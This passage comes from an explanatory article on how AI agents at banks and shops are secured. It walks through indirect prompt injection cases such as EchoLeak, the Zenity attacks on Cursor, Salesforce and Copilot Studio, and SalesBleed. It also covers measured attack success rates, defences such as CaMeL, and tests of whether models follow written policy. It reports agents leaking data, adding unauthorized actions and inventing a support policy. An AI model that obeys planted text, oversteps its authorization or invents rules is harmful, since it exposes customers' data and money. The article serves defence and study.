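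Banks have responded to this broad access with restrictions that are nearly as broad. Mills reported that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Bank of America also told customers to stop sharing their passwords with agents (Collins, 2026, *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*). Blocking an agent protects the account but also prevents tasks such as adding up a customer's grocery spending.

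The claims about agents acting on their own warrant some caution because they come from unnamed sources. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms, and Mills does not report that any customer lost money. Banks that cannot tell what a customer asked for would also struggle to know when an agent has exceeded its instructions. The complaint about shared passwords is better supported, because it follows from how a login works.

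Mills reported that most banks have authorised read-only access or are moving towards it, and they already offer it to budgeting apps such as Quicken. That access would be enough to answer the grocery question. For agents that need to spend, the brokerage Robinhood offers separate accounts with isolated funds, spending limits and a kill switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. A customer who puts $200 in such an account can lose roughly that amount at most through the agent, though Robinhood leaves the risk with the customer.

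### Why broad access is the easy choice

Broad permissions often save the deployer work. A connector's author does not know what each customer will need, so the connector tends to include many functions, and switching some off takes extra effort. OWASP also describes developers who try an extension, choose a better one and leave the first connected, so the model can still call it.

A shared key is convenient because the developer sets it up once and the assistant works for everybody. Per-user access requires each person to have an account in the connected system and to sign in. *How can I publish a CoPilot from Studio* (Duffy, 2026) describes this problem with an assistant built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which answered questions using data from ServiceNow, a system for managing support requests. Duffy's colleagues had no ServiceNow accounts. After more than a week, Duffy found a setting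 that made the assistant use Duffy's own credentials for everyone.

Duffy's access was read-only, so this may have been a sensible choice, but it still let colleagues see data through an account they did not have. Microsoft warns that users of such an assistant might retrieve information or perform actions that only the builder's account permits. According to its security-scan documentation, assistants use the users' own credentials by default, and builders get a warning if they change this setting. The platform allows the change unless an administrator forbids it. The safer default helps, but builders have a strong reason to change it when their assistant doesn't work.

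Common toolkits give little protection to developers who write their own software. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the agent-building toolkits LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for connecting agents to payments. All three let the developer choose which functions the model can call, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are allowed. In a test with simulated payments, LangChain's standard code changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic's own tool blocked the same call because the new account was not on a list of verified ones. The toolkits' makers leave that check to the deployer, which is reasonable only if deployers know they have to write it.

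Some connections don't even require a login. Many developers connect models to functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 live servers and reported that 41% offered their functions without authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30% used OAuth. Some of the open servers may provide only public information, so the share that exposes sensitive functions may be lower than 41%. Fixed keys provide no standard way for each user to sign in and consent, so only the servers using OAuth had a ready basis for per-user access.

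Surveys suggest that organisations often share logins. In Aembit's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), 43% of respondents said their organisations used shared service accounts for agents, and 31% let agents operate under employees' identities. About half gave agents separate identities, so many evidently used more than one method. Nearly three-quarters agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 228 people, and Aembit, which sells access controls for software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions (Business Wire carried the announcement). The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the practice they describe is consistent with organisations' incentives.

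### What narrow tokens cost

Microsoft says that when Copilot Studio administrators narrow an agent's access by requiring users' own credentials, users have to sign in to the connected services, and agents that run on a schedule fail because nobody is there to sign in. A nightly job that chases late parcels therefore needs some standing permission. The deployer can give that job its own account, limited to reading delivery dates and sending one kind of message, but someone has to design and maintain the account.

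Restricting queries to a user's permissions can also slow them down. In Baig and colleagues' system, one way of restricting a query to a user's permitted hotels made it take 57 times as long, because the database could no longer use its index. Writing the query differently let the database use an index again where the table had one for hotel numbers. Engineers can solve this problem, but a team that meets it shortly before a launch may be tempted to drop the restriction.

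A service that issues tokens still needs a program with broad authority. That program must be able to issue a token for any of the shop's 500,000 customers, so an attacker who controls it can reach all of them. Issuing tokens helps because this program can be small and the model does not decide whose token the program issues.

The service must also protect the tokens it holds. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx describe a large organisation's assistant that stored users' live sign-in tokens in readable form. A web server configuration error let the researchers reach the tokens without manipulating the model. They examined one employee's token, which allowed its holder to read profile data for everyone in the organisation's directory of millions of accounts. Tying a token to one user therefore limits access only if the operations it permits are also limited.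 The organisation has since fixed the problem.

Deployers also have to make many of these choices without settled guidance. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project at the US standards agency NIST, is still taking comments.

### A permitted action for a bad reason

Suppose the shop does all this well. Ana asks for a refund on a vase, and the code issues a token that permits one refund of up to $60 on that order within five minutes. The token would still work if Ana were lying about the damage, if she had only asked about the refund policy and the model misread her question as a request, or if someone had planted an instruction in the order's notes.

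*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the case of planted instructions this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a valid token does not establish authority for a specific request. A service should also determine whose authority the agent is using and for what task, which hard checks can do only in part.

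The token limits each loss to $60, but if the same mistake affects 2,000 customers, the shop pays out as much as $120,000 through tokens that were each correct. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such accumulation among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation. A daily cap on refunds across all customers would help in this example, but a cap low enough to stop mistaken refunds from adding up slowly might also block legitimate refunds after a bad week of deliveries.

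David C passes on a stricter rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that reads a courier's note could then no longer issue refunds, because couriers can't. This would stop a planted instruction in the note from triggering a payment, but it would also stop the assistant from issuing a refund when the courier truthfully reports that a parcel fell off the van.

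## Instructions hidden in the material the model reads

The note on Ana's order may come from someone who has never signed in to the shop, and Ana may never see it. If she asks where the parcel is and the model follows an instruction in the note, the shop's software runs the resulting tool call with the permissions it set up for her.

### From planted text to a tool call

Indirect prompt injection happens in four steps. An attacker puts text where the feature will read it, such as a mailbox, a web page or a support ticket. The feature later retrieves the text, either for an innocent user or for an automated job that nobody is watching. The model treats part of the text as an instruction. It then writes a tool call, which ordinary software executes.

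Attackers can usually get instructions into a company's systems easily, because companies want strangers to write to them. The text can also pass through other systems before a model reads it. The security company Zenity found hundreds of mailboxes that automatically turned incoming email into tickets in Jira, where developers track their work. According to Zenity's summary, *Pwn the Enterprise*, if a developer asked the coding assistant Cursor about such a ticket, Cursor could follow an instruction that an outsider had written in the email. In the demonstration, Cursor collected credentials from the developer's machine and sent them to the attacker.

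The harm this sequence can do depends on what the feature can access. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that an attacker can steal data through a feature that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If the feature can't communicate externally, a planted instruction can still spoil an answer, but it can't send the data out.

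An attacker who wants to change something needs only untrusted content and one function that makes the change. Zenity planted a support case in Salesforce, the customer database that many sales teams use, and waited for a sales representative to ask the Einstein assistant about open cases. The assistant then replaced the email addresses of the company's contacts with ones the attacker controlled, so the company's later messages would have gone to the attacker.

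Hidden instructions can also affect later conversations. Some features save notes about a user for later chats, and Zenity showed that a planted instruction could enter ChatGPT's saved memory and influence its later advice. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that such damage is much harder to undo when several agents share a memory than when there is only one agent.

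### EchoLeak and the Copilot Studio agent

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from outside could make it leak that material, a flaw they called EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, which did not require the employee to click on anything. The email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot's search pulled the email into the prompt alongside internal documents. The model then put private details into a web address in its answer, and the employee's software automatically contacted that address while displaying the answer.

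Data left Copilot through its display. Copilot had no function for sending email, so someone reviewing its list of tools might have missed this risk. The researchers got past Microsoft's classifier for spotting injected instructions, its filter for removing outside links, and its list of sites that the display could contact.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim published it, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection taking data from a production system, but researchers took the data, and there is no documented harm to a customer. In May 2026 Willison described a similar way to leak data from another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork. It could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and images in those messages could leak data when the user opened them.

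Tamir Ishay Sharbat, a researcher at Zenity, attacked a customer service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and modelled on one that the consultancy McKinsey uses, in work presented in August 2025. According to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025), Sharbat sent the agent a series of emails. It revealed its data sources and functions, then emailed back the customer records. The agent's normal job already gave it everything on Willison's list, because it read mail from strangers, looked up customers and replied.

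The case is on the border between direct and indirect injection, since the attacker's email was also the customer enquiry. The agent was a copy, so no McKinsey client lost data. But Zenity found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents exposed to the internet, though that count does not show how many held private records or would have disclosed them.

Sharbat said that such agents often filter their inputs and outputs, but have "no filter between the LLM and its tools". A hard check there could have stopped the agent from sending one correspondent every customer's records. Microsoft instead blocked the particular injection and paid Zenity $8,000. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, doubted that this solved the problem, because an attacker can reword the same instruction.

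### Cases from the second half of 2026

Salesforce has had to close more than one route by which data could leak. In September 2025, researchers at Noma Security planted instructions through a public sales enquiry form, and Salesforce's Agentforce leaked customer details when an employee asked about the enquiry. According to Willison, Salesforce responded by restricting the web addresses its agents could include in their output.

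A year later, Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported a new set of weaknesses called SalesBleed. Planted text again exposed customer data. The text got in much as it had in 2025, but this time the data left through DNS, the system computers use to find websites. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, explains that a single malicious enquiry could wait in the database until an employee asked the agent to process it.

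People other than security researchers are now planting instructions too. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026). In December, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, which it had been doing to counter abuse (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026).

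A personal agent that browses the web is therefore likely to encounter hidden instructions, some of them from large companies. Incident records are better evidence than demonstrations of how often these instructions cause actual harm.

### How often the attacks succeed

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports the largest measurement, from a public competition in March and April 2025. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent simulated tools and rules, and nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents built on 22 models break those rules. More than 60,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

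Indirect attacks, which plant instructions in text the model reads, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks typed into the chat box. When the goal was a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. This was not a controlled comparison, because participants chose their own targets and methods, but the gap is large enough that a deployer who tests only the chat box will probably miss the attacks more likely to succeed.

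*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor contest in which attackers generally also had to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used tools for jobs such as shopping and banking (4.8%) than against coding agents (2.5%).

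Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the preceding conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger. A stranger emailing a company would have to guess both.

Models have improved a great deal since, and fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in that contest succeed against some recent Gemini and Claude models. Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code, its coding agent, in a mode that screens the agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve each one. Willison reported in August 2026 that none of the 720 attack attempts, spread over 72 scenarios, succeeded against three current Claude models. He hoped the result would hold up but wanted more independent confirmation.

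A result from Google DeepMind supports that caution. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used AI agents as attackers. In each of 100 simulated scenarios, 16 agents shared notes and had up to 320 attempts to make the target model carry out a specific tool call unrelated to the user's request. When weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted all of the first 150 attempts in every scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and target, it resisted the first 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and all 320 in only 66. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, each resisted every attempt in just one scenario.

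A perfect score may only mean that the attacker was weak. But the experiment favored the attacker in some ways, since the researchers had switched off Gemini's external filters and most of the target actions were harmless, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor. A model that accepts such an action might still refuse to make a bank transfer. Kurakin and colleagues respond that an attacker can combine harmless steps to produce a harmful result.

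An attack's success also depends on how close the attacker's goal is to the user's request. *AgentDojo*, a widely used set of simulated tasks, usually gives the attacker a fixed goal unrelated to the request. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested goals close to the request, where the attacker wants a slightly wrong result. Success on a single attempt rose from 0.8% to 13.7% against GPT-5.6 Sol and from 0.7% to 3.4% against Claude Opus 5. With three attempts, success with these nearby goals reached 32.4% and 7.5%, respectively. Nearby goals are the greater worry for a refund assistant, because a planted instruction to refund the wrong amount looks much more like its normal work than an instruction to hand over the customer database.

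### Why a low rate per attempt is not enough

An attacker can usually keep trying after many failures, and the chance of success grows with repeated attempts, as it did with the improper refund. At 0.5% per attempt, the lowest rate in the 2026 contest, 1,000 independent attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. At the same rate, sending one email to each of 10,000 companies with the same assistant would produce about 50 successes, and no company would see more than one message.

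These calculations assume that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, which is not quite true. Participants never broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted, so a thousand attempts on a well-defended function may all fail. But Dziemian and colleagues found that successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so participants did not seem to be running out of attacks.

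Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest that attackers may become more likely to succeed as they keep trying. Their agents broke 13 of the 100 scenarios in the first 150 attempts. At that pace, about 74 scenarios would have survived all 320 attempts, but only 66 did. With so few scenarios, the difference could be chance, though it is also what one would expect if attackers learn from each failure.

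Real attackers often get less feedback. Someone who emails a stranger may see nothing until an attack works, and many failed attempts might alert the company. But attackers can practise on their own copy of the product, as Zenity did, and attacks that work on one model can also work on others. Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and the attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.

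Anthropic's result of zero successes in 720 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, or 40 in 10,000, if the attempts were independent. That would be an excellent error rate for most software features, but Willison argues that in security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, and the progress between Gemini versions suggests that this resistance can improve quickly. Against the strongest attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted 150 attempts in 3% of scenarios, 3.8 Flash in 34% and 4 Argon in 87%. Some of that gain may come from general ability, but ability alone does not reliably predict resistance. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of many models on the same tasks, attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano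 in 8.4%.

Training a model to resist injection can also protect it better against some attacks than others. In *On Task, Off Track*, fixed-goal attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained specifically against injection. Attacks with nearby goals succeeded 9.6% of the time, and 21.5% when the attacker had three attempts.

A model that resists an attack may still fail to complete the user's task. In *INFUSE*, attacks compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the material contained an attack. That drop might be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop a competitor's assistant from working.

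Filters are separate programs that look for injected instructions before the model reads the text, or for signs of them afterwards. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences against newly written attacks. Without a defence, 17.5% of the attacks succeeded. Two filters, PromptArmor and a small classifier based on the DeBERTa model, each reduced this to 7.5%. The agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor but only 40% with the classifier. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests a test of about 40 cases, so small differences mean little.

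Filters also tend to become less effective once attackers adapt to them. Kurakin and colleagues report that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, defeated twelve published defences by adapting their attacks, raising the attack success rate from nearly zero to over 90%. In their own smaller test, Kurakin and colleagues left Google's external defences on, and their agents still attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash successfully in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

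Based on these numbers, PromptArmor seems worth using because it stops more than half of the attacks with little apparent downside. But neither training nor filtering lets a deployer know which actions planted text will never trigger.

### Designs that keep planted text from choosing actions

That guarantee has to come from how the software is designed. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text has less control over what it does.

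| Design | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside material | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document |
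| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never sees outside text, while another reads the text and has no tools | Falsify a value that the planner passes on unseen |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and the program processes the outside text | Change the content that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

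Each design gives up some flexibility. An action selector can send Ana a link to the order page, but it can't read the order and explain why the parcel is late. An agent that plans first can't change its plan in response to what it reads, which protects it but also makes it less useful.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how one model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any outside material, while a second model, which has no tools, reads that material and extracts what the program needs. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before every tool call. If a planted email supplies a new recipient for a private file, the policy can block the transfer because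 the address came from an untrusted source, even if the program includes a legitimate step for sending files.

CaMeL gives strong protection in tests, but agents using it complete few of their tasks. *CapLite* (2026) compared defences on 15 small language models. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks, and the agents completed about 29% of their tasks under attack. Progent, a less strict defence, let through 676 attacks, and the agents completed 40.6%. Small models do poorly on many of these tasks anyway, so CaMeL did not cause all of the failures. *The Devil is in the Context* used a recent model and found that CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate of any defence, 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks, compared with 90% under PromptArmor.

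*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* is much more favourable, reporting that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in *AgentDojo* with comparable task performance. The two accounts probably differ because they consider different mixes of tasks. An agent asked to send today's schedule to a colleague can plan every step in advance, but one asked to do whatever the latest email from the accountant requires must read the email before it can plan. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 34 of 41 defences could not handle tasks of the second kind, because they accept instructions only from the user.

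This also makes fair comparisons difficult. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out that on some benchmark tasks an agent that plans in advance never needs the attacker's text, so the attack can't affect it, while on others it lacks information it needs. Deployers should therefore measure the loss of capability on their own customers' requests. The loss may be small for a support assistant with a dozen common tasks, but it could remove most of the value of a personal agent that people buy to handle anything in their inbox.

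Running costs are less of an obstacle. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that CaMeL's model charges were $5.40 for 17 computer tasks with up to five attempts each, or about 32 cents a task. Fides, another design that tracks where data came from, cost $76.07 for the same tasks.

A deployer can also restrict where data can be sent, without changing how the model plans. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing network requests. A planted instruction can still distort an answer, but an attacker has fewer ways to use it to extract private data. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was not meant for everyone because it makes the product less capable. Simon Willison welcomed it and inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker.

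A single wrong exception can undo a hard limit on what a model can do. Anthropic allowed Claude's chat assistant to open only web addresses that the user had typed or its search tool had returned, but made an exception for links on pages the assistant had already opened. In a demonstration that Willison described in July 2026, Ayush Paul used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

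The shop could limit the effect of the courier's note by keeping it from the model that handles refunds. A second model, with no tools, would read the note and say whether the courier reports damage, and the code would accept only yes or no. An instruction planted in the note could still turn a no into a yes and obtain a refund of up to $60 on that order, but it could not change the recipient, raise the amount or open another customer's record. The shop would still be exposed to false damage reports, as it was when employees read the notes.

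## Business rules that exist only in the prompt

The $60 limit on Ana's refund holds because the shop's code enforces it. The shop could instead write in the prompt that the model must never refund more than $60, and connect the model to a payment function that accepts any amount. If the model then proposed a $600 refund, the payment system would pay it.

A business rule that exists only in the prompt fails if the model misapplies it or a customer persuades the model to ignore it. The model can also invent a rule that the company never made.

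### Testing whether a model follows a written policy

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates the support desks of a shop and an airline. It belongs to a widely used family of tests from Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents. One language model plays the customer, following private instructions about who they are and what they want. The model under test gets the company's written policy and functions for reading and changing a database. When the conversation ends, ordinary code compares the database with the one final state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow. It also checks that the replies gave the customer any information they needed.

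In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items from the same order. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order, and the customer prefers whichever saves more money. The only correct result is to return the bottle for $54.04, however the conversation goes.

Code enforces some of the rules in these tests. For instance, the shop's code rejects a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules exist only in the policy text. The airline's free baggage allowance depends on membership level and cabin, but the booking function accepts any number of paid bags the model enters.

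GPT-4o, the best model at the time, completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's shop score fell by only 4.4 percentage points, while its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The shop's rules were close to common sense, so the model could often follow them without being given them. A deployer with mostly ordinary rules could therefore get a good test score and still learn little about how the model handles the unusual ones.

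### The chance of getting it right every time

Customers with the same problem should get the same answer. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k tries at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one try succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can run several attempts and keep one that works, but in a shop, a later correct refund doesn't undo earlier wrong ones.

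If a model succeeds at a single task with probability p on each independent try, pass^k is p^k. A model that handles a case correctly 90% of the time has a 0.9^8, or about 43%, chance of doing so for eight customers in a row, and about a 57% chance of getting at least one of them wrong.

Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task n times and counting the successes, c. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, which is C(c, k) / C(n, k). If nine of ten runs succeed, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 0.8.

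GPT-4o's 61% success rate on the shop tasks is an average over tasks with very different success rates. If its chance had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The measured figure was just under 25%, because the model got some tasks right almost every time and others only rarely. A single test will usually expose a case that nearly always fails, but it can easily miss one that fails one time in ten.

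### The newest scores

Models now do much better on the original kinds of task. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models routinely complete more than 80% of the airline, shop and telecom tasks on a single try. The telecom tasks come from τ²-bench, a 2025 version in which the simulated customer can also change the shared system (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026).

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek et al., 2026) introduced a harder test, τ-Banking, in March 2026. The test spreads a fictional bank's rules over 698 documents, and the average task requires about 19 of them and more than nine tool calls. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of tasks on a single try. Sierra later reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* leaderboard, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The top score has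 roughly doubled since launch, though the leaderboards may not use identical setups, and the leading model still fails almost half the tasks.

Finding the right document is only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues gave models exactly the documents each task required, the best score was still only 39.7%. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the model to cancel it instead.

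Models can also do too much. Sierra found that many carried out the correct actions and then added unauthorized ones, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement.

A deployer can't read these scores as rates of harm, because a model fails the task whether it refuses a valid refund or pays an invalid one. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed shop conversations, and only a quarter involved a wrong decision under the policy. More than half involved a wrong detail in a tool call or wrong information for the customer.

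A model can also pass the test while breaking a rule. If the policy requires the customer's confirmation and the model issues the correct return without asking, the final database is the same as if it had asked. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* also lists known problems, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Barres, one of the test's developers, says the March 2026 release included corrections. Most of the simulated customers simply want help, whereas real customers sometimes want money they aren't owed.

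### Customers who argue

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a simulated shop where each customer wanted something that the model's written policy explicitly prohibited. The customers could not see the policy. They kept pressing after a refusal and adapted to the model's replies. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 28% of conversations, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 34% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36%.

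These figures also overstate the rate of wrongful payouts, because some conversations included a request the customer was entitled to make, and a model that refused the improper request but didn't complete the proper one also failed. The 153 conversations per model covered only 17 scenarios, each in nine versions with different names and order details, so small differences between models mean little. Still, the models had the relevant rule available every time, and the same three models still failed in 12% to 22% of conversations when the simulated customers had no planned strategy for persuading them.

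In longer conversations that also contained an unrelated legitimate request, the average failure rate across six models rose from 39% to 56%. Repeating the rules doesn't seem to help. When two of the models were sent the full policy again partway through, their combined failure rate was 51.3%, compared with 50.4% without the reminder.

Refunds seem especially hard to protect with instructions. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested customer service agents on six kinds of misuse, including disclosing personal data and deleting records in bulk. When the malicious purpose was stated openly, the agents refused everything except some of the financial fraud. With optimised attacks, financial fraud succeeded 95% of the time against both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2. This is probably because honest and fraudulent refunds use the same tool call. Unlike a request to delete every customer record,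 a fraudulent request for an $80 refund looks wrong only to someone who knows the order and the policy.

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025), Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM found that several simple defences gave some protection, but not enough. Hashemi Rad and colleagues later compared two more substantial defences. The first was a set of hard checks based on the policy, which used each proposed tool call, the database and the results of earlier lookups. The second was another language model, which read the whole conversation and approved or blocked each call. On average, the hard checks lowered the failure rate by 8 percentage points and the second model lowered it by 9. Each left it at about 30%.

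The second model disrupted ordinary service more than the hard checks did. On a combined measure of refusing improper requests and completing matching honest ones, the hard checks raised the average score by 8.6 points, and the second model raised it by 2.0.

That is a modest result for hard checks, and it has two likely causes. Code that looks only at the database can't catch a violation that is visible only in the conversation, and a check that blocks actions can't make a model finish the legitimate part of a task. The shop can reduce the first problem by recording more facts as data. For example, one rule in the test prohibited sending a new gift card to an outside email address without prior approval. If staff record approvals in the database, code can check for one regardless of what the customer claims.

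### What a small error rate costs

Suppose a shop's AI assistant handles 20,000 refund requests a month and wrongly approves 0.5% of them. Those 100 refunds, at an average of $80 each, cost the shop $8,000 a month. The shop might reasonably accept this, since human staff also make mistakes and cost more than the assistant.

Suppose instead that 90 of the wrong refunds are for $40 and ten are for $440, which gives the same total. The shop moves its $60 cap into the payment code, which holds anything larger for staff to review. If staff reject all ten $440 refunds, the monthly loss falls to $3,600. But they also have to review the honest requests above $60. If 1,000 requests a month exceed the cap and each takes $5 of staff time, the shop spends $5,000 to save $4,400.

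So the cap may not pay for itself in an ordinary month. It is mainly useful in a month when customers discover how to get past the model.

The 0.5% rate describes customers who each explain their problem in their own way, so the mistakes are scattered. But all customers talk to the same model with the same instructions, so a phrasing that works for one person will probably work for others, whereas a trick that fools one human agent may not fool the next. Once somebody posts a phrasing that works, the 0.5% rate doesn't apply to the people who use it, because they aren't a random sample of customers. Instructions for the Instagram takeovers spread this way on Telegram.

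Suppose 3,000 people copy such a phrasing and it works a third of the time. If the cap exists only in the prompt and each successful request gets a $440 refund, the shop loses $440,000. With a $60 cap in the code, the same 1,000 refunds cost at most $60,000. That is still more than seven times the normal monthly loss, and the same people can come back the next day, so the shop also needs code that allows only one refund per item and limits how many automatic refunds each customer can receive.

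Testing before launch is unlikely to find the phrasing that gets around a rule before customers do. Even a large red-teaming competition covers only a small part of what customers might write, and customers have a financial reason to keep looking.

### When a sentence is the action

A payment cap doesn't limit what the model promises. If the assistant tells Ana, without calling any tool, that she can return the vase within a year, the shop may have to pay for the promise or lose a customer by breaking it. Making statements about prices, refunds and contract terms can therefore be a sensitive function even when the chat window is the only software involved.

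In April 2025, the coding assistant Cursor kept logging users out when they switched devices, according to Goldman (2025) in *A customer support AI went rogue*. Those who contacted support got an email from "Sam", an AI system, saying this was expected under a new login policy. eWeek reported that the email said Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription". The company had no such policy. Its co-founder, Michael Truell, apologised for the wrong answer and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out. By then, some users had reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

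PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) explains why this kind of error is convincing. A model that lacks an answer can invent something that sounds like a policy. The customer receives it through the company's official support channel and usually cannot distinguish it from a real rule.

The best-known legal case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within days, and Air Canada refused the refund.

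In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Roughly, this means that Air Canada owed the customer reasonable care, carelessly gave misleading information, and caused a loss when the customer reasonably relied on it. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including $650.88 in damages.

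Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another, so the link to the correct policy did not protect the airline.

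People sometimes read too much into the case. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the wrong answer may have come from a script rather than a language model. The decision does not bind other courts. The airline tried to rely on its contract terms but never submitted them, which leaves open whether a well-documented disclaimer would have helped.

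Lawyers still use the case as a starting point, as *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) does when considering whether a South African company would be responsible for a chatbot's misleading statements.

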